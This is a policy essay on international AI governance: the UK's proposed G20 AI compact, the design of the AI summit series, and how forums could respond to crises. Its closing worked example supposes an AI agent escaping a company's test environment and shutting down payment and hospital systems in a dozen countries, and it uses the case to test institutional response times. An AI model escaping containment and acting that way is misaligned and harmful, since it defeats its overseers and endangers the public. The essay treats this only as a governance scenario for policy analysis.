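Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, hopes to do for AI what Gordon Brown did for finance in 2009, according to a Politico analysis reported in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he first proposed a global AI agreement in September 2026, with Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs what he wanted the agreement to contain.

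The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. He also quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. That view is much closer to the warning at Bletchley than to anything in the New Delhi text.

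The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The G20 is informal but meets on a schedule, and the Manchester summit comes 363 days after Burnham's speech, longer than the preparations for NETmundial and Bletchley combined.

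The G20's main attraction is that the United States and China both belong to it, and their leaders normally make decisions themselves instead of sending an ambassador. Its 21 members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so most governments would have at best an indirect say. Even members can be left out. In November 2025 Donald Trump said he would not invite South Africa, a founding member, to the summit in Miami.

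Companies are not members either. Velasco argued that the Seoul commitments "simply could not have occurred" in a state-focused venue such as the G20. Burnham is trying to get round this by dealing with companies directly. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his speech. That may get the companies' agreement, but it gives campaigners and independent researchers no comparable way to take part.

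The American position is the largest obstacle. In September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Brown's agreement lasted partly because it came with a body to look after it, and the United States wants to rule out creating such a body for AI. Britain could try to use existing bodies, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute. This would make this British agency the unofficial caretaker of an international agreement, as it has been for the AI summits.

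American policy could still change. Curi (2026) described a divided administration in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, and Burnham was careful to credit the word "guardrails" to Trump.

Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One practical reason for waiting is that a national law might not match what other countries later accept. But Britain will be asking others to accept independent checks that it does not yet require at home.

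If the schedule holds, governments will be asked for three AI texts in seven months: the UN's common understandings in May, a summit declaration in June and the Compact in November. Burnham's announcement mentions neither the common understandings nor the Compact. Britain does not seem to be trying to bypass the UN, since it did not oppose the scientific panel, but the summit could have much the same effect if governments save their concessions for Manchester.

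### The Oxford plan for a lasting summit series

Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's preparations for Bletchley, was one of the main contributors to Velasco and colleagues' memo of January 2025. The group wanted to keep the summits and give them some of the strengths of a standing body:

| Part of the plan | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Two tracks | A core group of countries negotiates on the most capable AI, with leading companies probably as observers. The host invites a wider group to discuss AI in the public interest |
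| Three hosts | The previous, current and next hosts plan together, using an agenda that covers several years |
| Choice of host | Core members bid, region by region, and the group decides two years ahead |
| Small lasting secretariat | A few staff stay from one summit to the next, and each host adds its own |
| Interim meetings | Between the yearly summits, ministers and technical experts check progress on earlier promises |

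Here the summits came first, whereas normally a treaty creates an organisation, which then holds summits, as with the UN's climate convention. Velasco and colleagues thought this kept early costs low but might make later negotiations harder. They also explain why they did not hand the job to an existing organisation such as the OECD, which has suitable staff but does not include China.

The strongest objection concerns who would be in the core group. The memo's provisional list has 15 countries and the EU, but none of the countries is in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the memo, a small group can agree more easily, and countries with fewer resources already have a place in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The plan would therefore divide the work, with the core group handling the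 most advanced AI and the UN handling nearly everything else. This division is harder to defend because the most advanced AI could also harm countries outside the core group.

Switzerland, which is now preparing the 2027 summit, is not on the list either. Since only core members could host, it would not have been eligible.

It is also unclear why a government would pay for a summit if others chose its main subject. Velasco and colleagues concede that hosts' freedom to run summits as they liked helped attract leaders.

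Some summit hosts have already overlapped. Britain helped to run the Seoul summit after its own, India co-chaired Paris before New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India's case is not encouraging, because its declaration dropped much of what the Paris statement had covered. The overlap probably passes on contacts and practical knowledge, but in India's case it did not keep the summits on the same subjects. The agreed agenda might do that, but it would also restrict the host more than any other part of the plan.

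The memo allowed six months for naming the next three hosts and starting on a secretariat. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Velasco and colleagues reported that the series had hosts up to 2028, but they had to repeat most of their other proposals. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has taken on a little of the work. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), it promised regular video calls to keep experts' work in line with the next summit's aims.

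### A standing forum that can call emergency sessions

A standing forum could also respond faster if someone had the power to convene it in a crisis. António Guterres proposed something like this for the whole UN in 2021. His "Emergency Platform" would have brought together governments, companies and others after a shock that affected several regions, and he later listed large cyberattacks as an example. In 2024 governments asked him to consider ways to improve the UN's response "within existing authorities", which fell well short of an automatic trigger.

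The response to Chernobyl shows what a standing organisation can do. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet authorities said nothing in public for two days. The International Atomic Energy Agency brought in government experts to draft two conventions, which its members adopted at a special session on 26 September. One requires governments to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border. The conventions took 153 days, only six more than the Bletchley Declaration, and they bind the states that join them.

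The agency already had expert staff, an agreed membership and a budget, and the Soviet Union cooperated once the secret was out. The AI Dialogue has much less to work with, and its co-chairs serve for only one session. The first pair finished their work with an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Their successors took over on 16 October, so for 38 days there were no co-chairs to call anyone in a crisis.

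Someone would also have to decide what counts as an emergency, usually before the facts are clear. The World Health Organization has a procedure for this, but its expert committee still split over the new coronavirus on 23 January 2020, and the organisation declared an emergency only a week later. With AI, the government best placed to know what had happened would often be the home government of the company responsible, and it would have strong reason to call the event a technical fault. A rule that let, say, twenty affected states demand a session would solve part of this problem, but it would not make that government provide the evidence.

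### A summit series that plans its own end

Participants deliberately ended the Nuclear Security Summits and handed the work to existing organisations. If a series of AI summits had a fixed last meeting, its organisers would have to find a permanent body to continue any work worth keeping. Small states would have one fewer conference to attend once the series ended.

Few people involved seem to want this. The Oxford group argues for the opposite, and ITU approvingly describes the summits as having moved towards a "more structured, recurring process". Hosting brings prestige, so candidates keep appearing. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Japan has expressed interest in hosting a later summit.

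Some of the summits' work could move to other bodies fairly easily. The network of government institutes already runs joint tests without a summit. The UN panel could take over the International AI Safety Report, although keeping two reports offers some protection if either loses its funding. The promises made at the summits are harder to hand over. The nuclear summits could pass theirs to an agency with inspectors, but the AI summits have no such agency.

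The General Assembly's review, which may decide whether the Dialogue continues, runs until September 2028. If the Emirates held their summit early enough that year, governments could offer the Dialogue specific tasks while its mandate was still open. Without that, an end date would mostly mean that nobody followed up on the Seoul commitments.

### A worked example: a serious incident in February 2027

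The following example is based on calendars and mandates and is not a forecast. Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an AI agent escapes a company's test environment and shuts down payment and hospital systems in a dozen countries. Nobody outside the company knows whether this was an accident, a theft or a government operation.

| | By day 30 (3 March) | By day 90 (2 May) | By day 365 (1 February 2028) |
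|---|---|---|---|
| Summit host or G20 president | A leaders' video call and a short statement | A voluntary pledge by governments and companies | Texts from Geneva in June and Manchester in November |
| UN Dialogue and panel | Informal talks with the co-chairs | A revised programme for New York, which opens the next day | Perhaps common understandings; the Assembly's review under way |
| IGF | Online meetings of its cybersecurity network | A public account from engineers and affected users | One annual meeting, with Messages but no decision |

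A willing leader could act first. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia, then G20 president, held a leaders' summit by video 15 days after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. Britain could do the same. A statement issued after a month would be vague, because investigators would still be working out what had happened.

A pledge by day 90 is possible, since New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call 61 days after the attack. But no government was blamed for that attack. If the agent belonged to a leading American or Chinese company, the negotiation would be more like NETmundial, with a powerful government defending itself over each line of the text.

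The Dialogue would happen to open on day 91. The affected countries could all speak there on equal terms, and the company could be invited to answer them. But the meeting lasts only two days, and its mandate excludes military AI, so delegates would have grounds for refusing to discuss the agent if it turned out to belong to an army.

The handover to Geneva would then go wrong because the UN summary would arrive too late. In 2026 the co-chairs took 63 days to publish their summary. At the same pace, the 2027 summary would appear on 6 July, two weeks after the Geneva summit closes. The summit falls on days 140 and 141, which gives the Swiss about as long as Britain needed to prepare for Bletchley, and they have left room in the agenda for new developments. They could plausibly get a serious text on incidents, but only if they started drafting by March and did not wait for the UN summary.

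No summit or UN forum on AI has a mandate to make the company hand over its records, to send investigators, or to check a year later whether anyone had fixed the cause. The company's home government could do these things if it had suitable laws and wanted to use them. The Security Council could meet within hours and demand cooperation, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

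Even warning other countries is mostly voluntary. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, but nobody has to use it. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but those reports would go to British authorities. Burnham's guardrail on reporting incidents might become a duty to warn other countries, though not before November 2027. Governments could adopt a short version in Geneva in June, under which a government that learns of a dangerous AI incident on its territory would tell the countries affected within a day. Outsiders could check this promise, unlike most that summits have made about AI, by finding out whether the warning arrived.
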